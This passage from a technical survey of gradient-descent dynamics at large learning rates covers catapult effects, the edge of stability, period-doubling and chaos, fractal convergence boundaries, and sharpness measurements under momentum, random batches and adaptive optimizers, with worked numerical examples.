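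For example, take n = 1,000, λ₀ = 2, η = 1.5 and a starting output of 1. Under the two updates, the loss climbs from 0.5 to about 185 in five steps and then collapses, while λ falls to about 0.12, far below the threshold of 1.33. This is possible because the target is zero, so the weights can shrink toward zero and still fit the data. On the two-factor loss with target 1, by contrast, no minimum has sharpness below 2.

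Lewkowycz and colleagues then tested the two boundaries in networks with nonlinear units. They tracked the top eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix built from the gradients of the outputs, which stands in for sharpness in wide networks. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and a larger network trained on photographs, this eigenvalue fell below 2/η when the learning rate exceeded 2/λ₀, as predicted, after a rise in loss that lasted fewer than ten steps. The predicted upper boundary was too low for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. These networks kept training up to about 12/λ₀, three times the predicted limit, and the theory does not explain why they remain stable there.

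A catapult to a flatter minimum also occurs with losses other than squared error. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) derives one for deep linear binary classifiers trained with logistic or exponential loss, under conditions on how separable the classes are.

### Longer chains of weights

The last column of the table above gives the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current point. For two factors, this sharpness can only fall while η|r| is below √2. In *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023) proved that it also never rises in deeper chains with the loss ½(w₁w₂⋯w_D − 1)², from any starting point in a certain set. Roughly, the set contains points from which a step neither flips the sign of the product nor makes it too large, and whose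 gradient-flow minimum has sharpness at most 2√2/η. The proof shows that each step brings the squared weights closer together, and that more balanced minima are flatter.

Their second theorem bounds the final sharpness. If the gradient-flow sharpness has fallen to (2 − δ)/η, with δ at most 0.4, and the loss is at most δ²/200, then the run converges and its final sharpness is at least (2 − 2δ)/η. With δ = 0.1, the loss must be at most 0.00005, and the final sharpness is between 1.8/η and 1.9/η. The condition on the loss matters because, in their simulations, runs that came near the threshold with a large loss could end with sharpness well below it.

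To explain why a chain approaches the threshold gently instead of overshooting, Kreisler and colleagues compare gradient descent with an artificial process that holds the gradient-flow minimum fixed and updates only the product of the weights. The gradient-flow sharpness acts as a control parameter, much as η does for the double well. The product converges to 1 when this sharpness is below 2/η, and settles into a cycle or behaves chaotically when it is above. Real gradient descent on a four-weight chain changes the sharpness so slowly that the run stays close to the cycles of the artificial process. A single run at a fixed learning rate therefore moves backwards through the bifurcation diagram, towards simpler cycles, and reaches a minimum just as the sharpness arrives at 2/η.

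This means period doubling can occur within a single training run at fixed η. It also explains how the loss can fluctuate erratically while a hidden quantity falls steadily.

In experiments, the gradient-flow sharpness also falls steadily in models other than chains. Kreisler and colleagues computed it at every step of 100 runs of a regression model with squared parameters, about 70,000 steps in total. It fell in roughly 78% of the steps, and the largest single rise was about 0.1% of 2/η. For three image networks they had to simulate the flow numerically, so they used at most 1,000 training images and measured every 100 steps. In each network the gradient-flow sharpness fell to 2/η, apart from an occasional slight rise early on. These tests all used squared error. With the cross-entropy loss common in classification, the sharpness goes to zero as the fit becomes perfect, so the gradient-flow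 sharpness is no longer a meaningful measure.

### When every minimum is too sharp

Above η = 1, even the balanced minimum of the two-factor loss is unstable, so a burst cannot end by settling at a minimum. Chen and Bruna prove that if both weights stay positive and η is between 1 and 1.5, the imbalance |x − y| still decays to zero along the steps where xy is above 1. For η below about 1.121, they also prove that the run converges to a period-two orbit with x = y, which is the double-well cycle.

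Hofmann's identities imply that, near this cycle, every two steps multiply x − y by 3 − 2η. At η = 1.1 the factor is 0.8, so the difference halves in about six steps. The imbalance falls for as long as the oscillation lasts, and here the oscillation never stops. A user who lowers η after enough steps will therefore end close to the flattest minimum, as Chen and Bruna point out. Training that begins with η below 1 usually stops earlier, at whatever stable minimum it reaches.

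Chen and Bruna extend the result to a single ReLU neuron with a trainable output weight, trained to match another neuron on inputs spread evenly over a sphere. When the starting weights are small and the learning rate is slightly too large for any minimum to be stable, the neuron's direction converges to the correct one. The sizes of its two layers settle into the same balanced cycle, so the scale of its output keeps oscillating.

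### Successive thresholds in deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by L matrices in turn, and training adjusts them until their product equals a target matrix. The target stretches certain input directions by fixed factors, its singular values s₁ > s₂ > …, and sends each to its own output direction. If the layers start out aligned with these singular directions, each direction trains separately, as a chain of L numbers whose product should equal sᵢ. The curvature of direction i at the balanced minimum is

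L·sᵢ^(2 − 2/L)

so each direction has its own stability threshold, and the strongest direction crosses first as η rises.

Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, prove that in such a network the directions past their thresholds have a period-two orbit around the balanced minimum while the rest stay at their correct values. They simulated a three-layer network with singular values 10, 9.5 and 9, for which the formula gives these thresholds:

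| Singular value | Curvature at the balanced minimum | Direction oscillates above η = |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.6 | 0.0309 |
| 9.5 | 60.4 | 0.0331 |
| 9 | 56.2 | 0.0356 |

One, two or three singular values oscillated, depending on the learning rate, as expected from the thresholds. At the lowest of the three learning rates, the second singular value also oscillated for a while before settling. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to imbalance between the layers, since the unbalanced minima near the starting point are sharper than the balanced one. They also prove that sustained oscillation removes this imbalance when the initial weights are small enough, which extends the two-factor result to deeper models.

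The theorem proves that the orbit exists, but not that runs settle into it. For two layers, the double-well calculation applies to each direction, and the two-cycle attracts runs only while ηsᵢ is below 1.236. Chen and Bruna's simulations of factoring a matrix into two match this, with a two-cycle for ηs₁ between 1 and 1.23, a four-cycle up to 1.28, and irregular motion above that. Through most of this range, the largest singular values of the two factors stayed equal.

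Alignment is the other weak point. Small errors in alignment mix two singular directions, and in a two-layer network the curvature of this mixing is s₁ + s₂. Hofmann proves that when the strongest direction is on its two-cycle and the second has converged, small misalignments die out if and only if

η(s₁ + s₂) < 2

With ηs₁ = 1.1, for example, alignment holds only if ηs₂ is below 0.9. The second direction would begin to oscillate by itself only at ηs₂ = 1, so alignment fails first. So in two-layer models, the directions after the first start oscillating one after another only if training starts from perfect alignment.

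It is unclear whether this also undermines the three-layer example. Ghosh and colleagues also list the curvatures of the mixing directions. For the two strongest directions, their formula gives a curvature of 62.5, which lies between the first two entries of the table. By the ordinary threshold rule, alignment would then be lost at η ≈ 0.0320, again before the second direction reaches its threshold. They argue that the weights do not oscillate in the mixing directions, because these directions are orthogonal to the weights. That is true for exactly aligned weights, but Hofmann's two-layer result shows that it need not hold when the alignment is slightly off.

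Chen and Bruna had reached the same bound, η(s₁ + s₂) < 2, through an approximate analysis without a full proof. In their simulations over a grid of values of ηs₁ and ηs₂, training began to diverge roughly at this bound. Hofmann's simulations past the bound instead stayed finite and ended in a persistent, misaligned oscillation with nonzero loss.

When the singular values are well separated, crossing the first threshold can be useful. If s₂ is half of s₁, the best learning rate below the threshold leaves a third of the slowest-shrinking error after each step. Hofmann calculates that a learning rate above it, with ηs₁ ≈ 1.12, leaves only 12%. The strongest direction then converges to a cycle instead of its correct value, so the user has to lower η at the end.

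### Minima that compute different functions

In all these linear models, the choice among minima has no effect on predictions. Every minimum of the two-factor loss multiplies its input by 1, and every minimum of the deep linear network computes the target matrix. A nonlinear unit changes this. Hofmann considers a neuron with input weight w and output weight v, trained on one example:

L(w, v) = ½(v·tanh(w) − 1)²

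The function tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1, so a neuron with large w is saturated, meaning its output hardly changes with w. The minima again form a curve, v = 1/tanh(w). Their sharpness is very high near w = 0, falls to 0.828 at w ≈ 1.22, and rises toward 1 as the neuron saturates. Saturated minima are stable below η = 2. Between η = 2 and η ≈ 2.414, the only stable minima are those in a window around w ≈ 1.22, which runs from about 0.96 to 1.80 at η = 2.2.

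Suppose the neuron computes v·tanh(wz) for an input z, and the training example was z = 1. The flattest minimum and a saturated one with w = 5 both correctly output 1 for this example, but for an input of 0.5, the flattest minimum gives 0.65 and the saturated one gives 0.99. A learning rate of 2.2 rules out the saturated solution, so in this model the step size restricts which function gradient descent can settle on, not just how the weights represent it. Stability alone does not guarantee that a run that leaves the saturated region will reach the window. The training example also does not determine the correct output for 0.5, so whether the flatter solution is better depends on facts outside the model.

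## Chaos proved and simulated in models fitted to data

A gradient descent step that improves the fit to one training example usually changes the errors on the others. This interaction makes exact analysis hard, so most proofs of chaos concern a single example or data chosen so that the examples do not interact. Simulations show how much of the proven behavior also occurs on other data.

### The cubic map returns

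Chen and colleagues study quadratic regression, in which the output is a quadratic function of the weights. In the simplest case, an example with input X and target y gives the output (X·w)². Let e be the error of this output. The rescaled error z = 2η‖X‖²e then follows

z → z(z² + (a − 2)z + 1 − 2a), with a = 2ηy‖X‖²

This is the double-well map written in terms of the error instead of the weight, with a in place of the learning rate, so the thresholds are the same.

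Chen and colleagues also prove that the map becomes chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke somewhere between a = 1 and a = 2, though they do not calculate where. The map then has cycles of every length, and uncountably many starting points whose runs repeatedly approach each other and separate.

A proof of Li–Yorke chaos does not establish that a typical run is irregular. On the double well at η = 1.7, the weight cycles through six values and its square, the network's output, cycles through three (0.526, 1.715 and 0.080). Li and Yorke proved that a three-cycle implies chaos in their sense, but this three-cycle is stable, and almost every bounded run settles into it.

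The result extends to many examples if their inputs are orthogonal, because a step that fits one example then leaves the outputs for the others unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove this for quadratic regression and for a two-layer network that squares its hidden units and trains only its first layer. In that network, each example has its own cubic map, whose parameter a is proportional to the example's target and to the squared length of its input.

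Suppose three inputs have equal length and targets 1, 2.2 and 2.7, and the learning rate gives the first example a = 0.5. The other two have a = 1.1 and a = 1.35. The network fits the first example exactly, alternates forever between two outputs for the second, and is past the end of the period-doubling cascade for the third. In this model, the learning rate determines which examples the network can fit, and as it increases, the network stops fitting those with the largest targets first.

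In simulations with 80 orthogonal examples, training showed the predicted regimes. Similar regimes appeared with non-orthogonal data, for which there is no proof.

### A rise to the threshold, then the cascade

Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, find the same map in a two-layer linear network trained on one example. Their model resembles the one that Lewkowycz and colleagues used for the catapult, except that the target y is positive instead of zero. This lets the sharpness rise. To first order in η, one step changes λ, the trace of the Hessian, by

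−4η(‖x‖²/N)·Δf·(Δf + y)

where Δf is the error, Δf + y is the output, and N is the "effective width", which depends on the number of hidden units and how the network scales its weights. The change is positive whenever the output lies between zero and the target. The weights have to grow to reach the target, and λ grows with them.

The model's fixed points explain the rest of the path. The point where all weights are zero is a saddle. Runs that start with larger weights can first drift towards this saddle, so λ falls and levels off before it rises. The perfect fits form a line on which λ equals the sharpness, and they are stable where λ is below 2/η. At two other fixed points, both unstable, the output and λ stay constant while the weights keep changing.

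No perfect fit has λ below 2‖x‖y/√N, so all of them are unstable once η exceeds

η_c = √N / (‖x‖y)

With ‖x‖ = 1 and y = 2, η_c is 0.5 for N = 1 and 5 for N = 100. If λ starts at 2, a wide network diverges at a learning rate of roughly 4/λ = 2, so the network with N = 100 never reaches the regime of sustained oscillation. Kalra and colleagues tested the corresponding prediction on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. As predicted, networks with smaller initial weights were more likely to reach the edge of stability.

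Above η_c, runs approach a line on which the two layers are balanced. The substitution z = ηΔf/(η_c·y) turns the motion along this line into exactly the map above, with a = η/η_c. For η_c = 0.5, the four-cycle appears at η = 0.618 and the cascade ends at 0.651. Motion restricted to the line would stay bounded up to η = 1, but the full model diverged above about 0.8 in the simulations, so the directions off the line also affect when the model diverges.

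Like the double well, the model does not reproduce the fall in loss over longer periods that real networks show at the edge of stability. Its loss oscillates along with the sharpness.

### Which data show the cascade

Kalra and colleagues tested whether the period-doubling cascade persists with many examples by training two-layer linear networks on two sets of 5,000 examples, one with random inputs and one from CIFAR-10. On the random inputs, the late-time sharpness went through period doublings as η rose. On CIFAR-10, it filled dense bands instead. Its fluctuations on CIFAR-10 were slow and correlated over many steps at small learning rates, and fast oscillations like those of the cascade appeared only at larger ones.

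The difference seems to come largely from the spectrum of the data. Random inputs vary about equally in all directions, while photographs vary a lot in a few directions and progressively less in the rest. When Kalra and colleagues gave random inputs a spectrum like that of photographs, the dense bands appeared. This is good evidence because the experiment changed the suspected cause directly. But the spectrum can't be the whole explanation, because nonlinear networks also produced dense bands on synthetic tasks with random inputs.

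A clean cascade is therefore a poor test for period doubling in practical networks, because one would expect no clean cascade on natural data even from a linear network that goes through the whole cascade on random data.

### Cycles on a convex loss

All of this can also happen when the loss has only one well. Logistic regression, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes, has a convex loss. For each example, the loss is close to zero when the prediction is confidently correct and rises almost linearly as the prediction becomes more confidently wrong. If no choice of weights classifies every example correctly, the data are "non-separable" and the loss normally has a single minimum.

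In *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024) ran gradient descent on two real datasets of this kind, with 1,024 random starts and 500,000 steps for each learning rate. Every run appeared to converge for η below 2/λ, where λ now denotes the sharpness at the minimum. As η increased beyond 2/λ, period doublings appeared, followed by chaos. On a small artificial dataset with η = 35, one start led to a two-cycle and another to an eight-cycle. This cannot happen within one well of the double-well loss, because each well has at most one stable cycle while runs stay inside it.

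Keeping η below 2/λ guarantees convergence only from starting points near the minimum. For data with a single feature, Meng and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges from every starting point for η up to 1/λ. For any η between 1/λ and 2/λ, they construct a dataset on which some runs end in a stable cycle, even though the minimum is also stable. With two or more features, such datasets exist even for η below 1/λ.

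One of their examples is simple enough to follow by hand. There is a single weight w, and it classifies an input x correctly when wx is positive. The data consist of 250 copies of x = 1, 200 copies of x = −1 and 15 copies of x = 70. The minimum is at w ≈ 0.223, and η = 1.5/λ ≈ 6.28. A run from 0.5 converges to the minimum, but a run from 1.2 enters the cycle

14.54 → 11.84 → 9.14 → 6.44 → 3.75 → 1.19 → −0.09 → 14.54

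The 15 outliers cause this. While w is clearly positive, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. As soon as w is slightly negative, all 15 are misclassified, and their large inputs produce a gradient step that returns w to 14.54. From there, w descends the nearly straight slope again.

Features in the real datasets lay between −1 and 1, which may be why no such cycles appeared there. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) takes up the question of whether inputs of equal size rule these cycles out. With one feature they do, and the reason is short. Let every x be 1 or −1, and let c be the share of examples with x = 1. The update is w → w − η(σ(w) − c), where σ(w) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and λ = c(1 − c). On a two-cycle, σ must take two values c + s and c − s that satisfy

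ln[(c + s)/(1 − c − s)] − ln[(c − s)/(1 − c + s)] = ηs

The left side is always greater than 2s/λ, so a two-cycle requires η above 2/λ. If a continuous map of an interval into itself has no two-cycle, every run converges to a fixed point, and here the only fixed point is the minimum. This argument fails with more features, because a map can then have longer cycles without a two-cycle.

Meng and colleagues also use these cycles to build an example in which sharpness stays high. It combines seven copies of the problem above, each with its own weight and each started one step behind the last. One copy is then always at −0.09, where the curvature is greatest. The sharpness stays constant at about 1.5 times 2/η and the loss never falls, even though the sharpness at the minimum is below 2/η. Sharpness therefore does not always return to the threshold, and any explanation of why it does in networks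 must rely on something this example lacks.

### Settling into a distribution

A chaotic run never settles at a point, but the share of its time that it spends in each region can settle. In *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, Kong and Tao study losses with a smooth large-scale shape and very fine ripples, such as

x²/2 + ε·sin(x/ε)

for a tiny ε. The ripples have a height of about ε, but their slope reaches 1 and their curvature reaches 1/ε. If η is much larger than ε, successive steps land at practically unrelated places on the ripples, and the ripple slope acts like a random push.

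Kong and Tao prove what happens if the push really is random. When the large-scale shape f₀ is strongly convex and the push has variance σ² in every direction, the long-run density is close to a multiple of

exp(−2f₀(x)/(ησ²))

For the loss above, σ² is ½, and the density is a bell curve around zero with variance η/4. At η = 0.1 its standard deviation is about 0.16. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the interval within one standard deviation of zero contains about 50,000 ripples, each with its own local minimum. Gradient descent with a tiny learning rate would stop at one of these minima.

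The link to the deterministic algorithm is less complete. If deterministic runs have spread-out long-run distributions, and these converge as ε shrinks, then the limit is a long-run distribution of the random version. Kong and Tao assume that such distributions exist, and they construct exceptions in which the only long-run distribution is concentrated at a single point. In one dimension, they prove Li–Yorke chaos for small enough ε. Their simulated runs closely matched the predicted densities.

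Chaos begins before a run can leave its ripple. Kong and Tao simulated f₀ = x⁴/4 with ripples −ε·cos(x/ε) and ε = 0.001. Near the centre f₀ is negligible, so with u = x/ε and k = η/ε the update is u → u − k·sin(u). The minimum loses stability at k = 2. In the simulation, the run alternated between two points at k = 2.5 and became chaotic near k = 3.5. The edge of the ripple is at u = π, and the furthest that a step from inside can land is

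√(k² − 1) − arccos(1/k)

which reaches π at k ≈ 4.60. Between about 3.5 and 4.6, runs that start in the central ripple therefore never leave it, even when they are chaotic. Only at larger k can they explore the large-scale shape.

It is unclear whether the losses of real networks have such ripples. Kong and Tao trained a network with 16 hidden units to predict the noise of aircraft wing sections. Gradient descent settled into a distribution at η = 0.02 but converged to a local minimum at η = 0.0005. This fits the theory, but any loss whose minima are too sharp for the larger learning rate would give the same result, with or without ripples.

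If the long-run distribution is stable, averaging predictions over the run should give steadier results than using only the final network. Chen and colleagues tested this by averaging the predictions of the networks from every step so far. The average smoothed the test loss at η = 48 and η = 60, but η = 36 gave the best test error. Averaging also leaves a bias. The average output on the double well's two-cycle is ½(1 + 1/η), which is 0.955 at η = 1.1 instead of the correct 1.

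### Runs that settle somewhere unpredictable

The chaotic runs described so far stay on chaotic attractors, so training never settles. Training can also be unpredictable when almost every bounded run settles. The motion is then irregular only for a while (a chaotic transient), and a tiny change in the starting point can change which minimum the run reaches.

How one would detect chaos in training depends on whether the chaos lasts. On a chaotic attractor, the long-run Lyapunov exponent is positive and averages over time are informative. After a chaotic transient, the exponent is no longer positive and the loss curve ends like any other, so one has to compare runs from slightly different starting points to notice the chaos.

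The two-factor loss ½(xy − 1)² has such transients. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, prove that, for almost every start, gradient descent converges if η is below both 1 and

8 / (S + √(S² − 16(xy − 1))), where S = x² + y²

and fails to converge to any minimum if η is above either of them. For the start x = 3, y = 1, the critical learning rate is 0.438. With η fixed at 0.4 and y at 1, the boundary between convergence and divergence lies at x ≈ 3.1394. Iterating the update from starts close to it gives:

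| Starting x | Sharpness of the minimum reached |
|---|---|
| 3.100 | 2.04 |
| 3.110 | 2.16 |
| 3.120 | 2.08 |
| 3.130 | 3.01 |
| 3.135 | 3.58 |
| 3.138 | 2.40 |
| 3.140 | diverges |

The stable minima have sharpness between 2 and 5. Liang and Montúfar prove that a starting point drawn at random from any neighbourhood of a boundary point, however small, has a positive chance of leading to a minimum with sharpness in any given part of this range.

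The motion on the boundary explains this. On the boundary, the scaled residual z = η(xy − 1) follows z → z³ − 3z at every learning rate. This is the double well's map at η = 2, the largest learning rate at which its iterates stay bounded, and small differences triple at each step on average. Gradient descent started just inside the boundary follows this motion for some steps before dropping towards a minimum, and it does so for longer the closer it starts to the boundary.

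During the transient, |z| can come close to 2. Finite steps shrink the imbalance between the weights only while |z| is below √2, so the preference for flatter minima can fail here. Liang and Montúfar conclude that no simple bias towards flat or balanced solutions remains near the critical learning rate. The final sharpness is still limited to 2/η. The table suggests that the erratic zone is narrow in this example, since the result hardly changes between 3.100 and 3.120.

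### Fractal boundaries

On the two-factor loss without weight decay, it is easy to predict whether a run converges, because the boundary between starts that converge and starts that don't is a smooth curve, apart from a set of starts with total probability zero. Liang and Montúfar prove that adding weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, makes the boundary self-similar. When they describe each start by the product of the weights and their total squared size, three smaller, distorted copies of the boundary cover the whole boundary.

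A chart of all starting points can be coloured white where the run converges and black where it diverges. If the border between the two is a smooth line, it looks straighter under magnification. The outcome is in doubt only for starting points closer to the border than the measurement error, so measuring ten times more precisely leaves a tenth as many in doubt. If the border is fractal, magnification shows white spikes reaching into the black, with smaller spikes on them, and so on at every scale, and extra precision helps less.

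The fractal dimension of the border determines how quickly the share of starting points with uncertain outcomes shrinks as measurements become more precise. A smooth curve has dimension 1, so the share would shrink in proportion to the measurement error. For one choice of target and penalty, Liang and Montúfar estimate a dimension of 1.249, so the share shrinks like the error to the power 2 − 1.249 = 0.751. A thousandfold gain in precision then reduces the share by a factor of about 180 instead of 1,000, which is a moderate loss of predictability.

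Weight decay also leaves only two minima when each layer has one weight, and a run that converges to a minimum may reach either the nearer or the farther one. Both outcomes occur arbitrarily close to infinitely many boundary points. A small enough learning rate ensures that the run reaches the nearer minimum, except from a set of starting points of measure zero. For the start x = 3, y = 1 with a penalty of 0.05(x² + y²), the bounds are η < 0.429 for convergence and η < 0.214 for convergence to the nearer minimum, both subject to the same exception.

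The proofs extend to matrix factorization if the columns of the two factors start out orthogonal. For other starting points and for neural networks, the evidence comes from simulations. Liang and Montúfar trained a three-layer ReLU network on two classes of CIFAR-10 for 5,000 steps, using the same starting point in every run. At moderate learning rates, the final sharpness followed a smooth curve close to 2/η. At larger ones, slight changes in the learning rate made it jump between almost all values below 2/η. When they used weight decay and 3,000 steps, a plot of final loss over a slice of starting points also looked fractal. Because the runs had a fixed length, some of the scatter may come from runs that had not yet settled.

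## Sharpness measured during the training of neural networks

Most of the small models leave out the rise in a network's sharpness to 2/η at fixed η. Stanisław Jastrzębski and co-workers conjectured this rise in 2020 from experiments with random batches. Cohen and colleagues credit them with the idea, and established the rise for full-batch gradient descent by tracking the sharpness throughout training.

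Even a small network's Hessian is too big to write out in full. The main network in these experiments has roughly 650,000 parameters, so its Hessian has over 400 billion entries. But multiplying the Hessian by a given vector takes only about as much computation as a few gradients, and repeated multiplication turns almost any vector towards the direction of greatest curvature. Sharpness can therefore be measured in small networks, though doing so in large ones takes a lot of computation.

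### A small network at η = 0.01

Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They first used squared error and a very small learning rate, 2/600, for which the threshold is 600. After a brief dip, the sharpness rose until the network classified 99% of the images correctly, but it never reached 600, so this progressive sharpening occurred without instability.

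They then trained the same network at η = 0.01, where the threshold is 200, and paused when the sharpness reached it. After resuming, they tracked the weights along the direction that had been sharpest at the pause. The weights oscillated along it with growing size, as they would on a parabola that is too steep. The loss kept falling smoothly at first, because the oscillation was too small to affect it, then spiked about 215 steps after the sharpness crossed the threshold.

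A delay of this length is unsurprising because the oscillation can grow slowly. At a sharpness of 204, for example, each step multiplies it by −1.04, so it takes 215 steps to grow by a factor of about 4,600.

The loss kept falling, though unevenly, over the 1,000 steps that Cohen and colleagues plotted, whereas on a parabola the run would have diverged from this point. In their runs, the sharpness generally then stays at or just above 2/η for most of the remaining training. The next few eigenvalues of the Hessian also rise and level off near 2/η.

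Cohen and colleagues tested whether the learning rate stops the rise in sharpness or whether no sharper regions were available to the network. They trained at η = 2/200 until step 6,000, well after the sharpness had levelled off at 200, and then cut η to 2/300. The sharpness began to rise at once and levelled off again at the new threshold of 300. Because only the learning rate changed, this is good evidence that the learning rate had been holding the sharpness down, though it does not show how.

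The path before the threshold depends much less on η. When Cohen and colleagues plotted sharpness against time (steps multiplied by η), the curves for different learning rates coincided until each reached its own threshold. Up to that point, every run followed gradient flow. For networks like this one, you can therefore use the highest sharpness along the flow to predict which learning rates will reach the threshold. This doesn't hold for every network, since a deep linear network and a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, left the flow before reaching the threshold.

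### How general the rise is

Cohen and colleagues repeated the experiment with eleven architectures on the 5,000 images, training each with squared error and, separately, with cross-entropy. They also trained a Transformer on the WikiText-2 language task, a small network on a one-dimensional regression problem, and deep linear networks on random data. The sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed near it in each case.

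Cohen and colleagues measured how far the sharpness would rise if nothing limited it, using three standard networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. When they approximated gradient flow numerically for one of these, a VGG network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need η below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to keep the sharpness under the threshold throughout training. With η = 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps. The threshold at that learning rate is only 12.5, so this run must leave the gradient-flow path early and reach a low loss through much flatter regions.

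Staying stable slows training less in the tanh network, but the slowdown is still considerable. With cross-entropy, training took 3,700 steps at a learning rate that never reached the threshold and 1,000 steps at a larger one. Shrinking η as the sharpness rises doesn't help either. Cohen and colleagues set η to 1/sharpness at every step, as the quadratic approximation recommends, but a fixed η of 1/(initial sharpness) did much better, even though it often made the loss rise.

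Progressive sharpening has exceptions. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness drops late in training because the curvature of the loss shrinks as predictions become confident. With two classes, this curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class, so it falls from 0.24 at p = 0.6 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Sharpening is also weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. Under one common way of scaling the weights, it vanishes as the width goes to infinity. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would settle.

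So many different networks behave this way that the effect is very unlikely to be specific to one architecture or loss. Cohen and colleagues wrote that they did not know why progressive sharpening occurs, or whether sharp solutions differ from flat ones in any important way. Sharpness describes the loss around one setting of the weights, and a curve of sharpness against time doesn't show what the network does with new inputs. On the two-factor loss, minima of very different sharpness represent exactly the same function.

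### Momentum

Few practitioners use plain gradient descent. A common addition is momentum, which in Polyak's form keeps a running sum of past gradients, v → βv + ∇L, and updates the weights by −ηv. The number β, often 0.9, controls how slowly old gradients fade. The threshold becomes

(2 + 2β)/η

which for η = 0.01 and β = 0.9 is 380 instead of 200.

Adding old gradients makes training more stable because, at the threshold, the gradient along the sharpest direction reverses at every step, so the old gradients partly cancel the new one. This effectively multiplies the step by 1 − β + β² − … = 1/(1 + β). Nesterov's form of momentum evaluates the gradient at a point further ahead, and its threshold is (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)), or about 136 in the same example. Cohen and colleagues trained their tanh network with both forms at several values of β, and the sharpness rose to the predicted level each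 time.

### Random batches

With gradients from random batches, the picture is less tidy. Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness of the full loss then doesn't always settle at a fixed value, and that smaller batches keep it lower. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, proposed that full-batch sharpness is simply the wrong quantity to look at. Each step uses the gradient of one batch, so what matters is the curvature of that batch's loss along that gradient. If g and H are the gradient and Hessian of a random batch, they define batch sharpness as

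E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²]

where E is the average over batches.

Suppose there are two equally likely batches. The first has curvature 250 in one direction and none elsewhere, the second has curvature 250 in a perpendicular direction and none elsewhere, and both have their minimum at the same point. The average loss has curvature 125 in each of these directions, so its sharpness is 125, but the batch sharpness is 250. With η = 0.01, the threshold 2/η is 200. Full-batch gradient descent multiplies the error in either direction by 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 and converges quickly. With random batches, each step on the first batch multiplies the error in the first direction by −1.5, and steps on the second batch leave it unchanged. The error therefore grows without limit, although the full-batch sharpness is below 2/η.

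Andreyev and Beneventano trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there for every batch size, while the full-batch sharpness levelled off at a lower value.

Batch sharpness near 2/η may not indicate instability, because random gradients make the weights jitter even where the loss is flat. Andreyev and Beneventano show that a similar ratio, with the full-batch Hessian in the numerator and the full-batch gradient in the denominator, is near 2/η whenever the weights oscillate for any reason. To tell instability from jitter, they raised η or shrank the batch partway through training. When they did this after batch sharpness had reached 2/η, the loss spiked and batch sharpness then settled at the new threshold. The same changes made earlier produced no spike.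 The full-batch sharpness was below both the old and the new threshold, so it cannot explain the difference.

They also added artificial noise to full-batch gradient descent. Randomly reweighting the training examples held the full-batch sharpness down, but Gaussian noise did not, even when its size in each parameter matched that of the noise from real batches of 16. This fits the two-batch example, where the instability comes from curvature that differs between batches and would disappear if the noise affected only the gradients.

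How far below 2/η does the full-batch sharpness settle? Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived a formula for the gap,

ηkσ²/(4α)

Here σ² is the variance of the batch gradient along the sharpest direction, α is the rate at which training would otherwise raise the sharpness, and k is the strength of the feedback that lowers it. They tested it at η = 0.01 on a tanh network like the one Cohen and colleagues used. The sharpness settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. The effect was much larger in a convolutional network, where the sharpness was 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50.

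Since σ² is inversely proportional to the batch size, the gap should double when the batch size halves. In the tanh network it grew by a factor of about 2.4. The measured noise grew by a factor of about 2.3, which accounts for most of the excess over 2, so the formula's dependence on noise looks roughly right. The predicted absolute size of the gap is harder to check because it is sensitive to how one measures α.

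Andreyev and Beneventano, by contrast, found that the gap follows no power law in the batch size. Part of the disagreement may arise because they subtract the sharpness from 2/η, while Liao and colleagues subtract it from the level that full-batch training reached. When the batch size rises from 50 to 1,000, the gap from the full-batch level falls from 17 to 0.4. The gap from 2/η falls from 9.2 to −7.4, and it cannot follow a power law because it changes sign.

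When batches are small, momentum lowers the sharpness at which training settles instead of raising it. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that batch sharpness settles near 2(1 − β)/η with small batches and approaches 2(1 + β)/η only with large ones. For η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, these levels are 20 and 380. In small batches the random part of the gradient dominates. It doesn't reverse at every step, so old gradients no longer cancel, and each one moves the weights by a total of η(1 + β + β² + …) = η/(1 − β) times its size. The small batches had at most 16 images out of 8,000, and much practical training on CIFAR-10 falls between the small-batch and large-batch regimes.

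No theorem shows that batch sharpness above these levels causes instability with momentum, so the evidence again comes from interventions. Raising β partway through small-batch training caused a spike in the loss, as the lower threshold predicts.

In one of their comparisons, training with small batches settled at about the same sharpness with momentum at learning rate η as without momentum at η/(1 − β). The two runs nevertheless remained different in both their weights and the functions they computed, so the sharpness at which a run settles is not enough to identify the solution it finds.

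### Optimizers that rescale the gradient

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, and its relatives RMSprop and AdaGrad divide each parameter's step by a running measure of how large its gradients have been. If P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors, the update without momentum is −ηP⁻¹∇L. Rescaling the parameters by P^½ turns this into ordinary gradient descent, with the Hessian replaced by

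P^(−½) H P^(−½)

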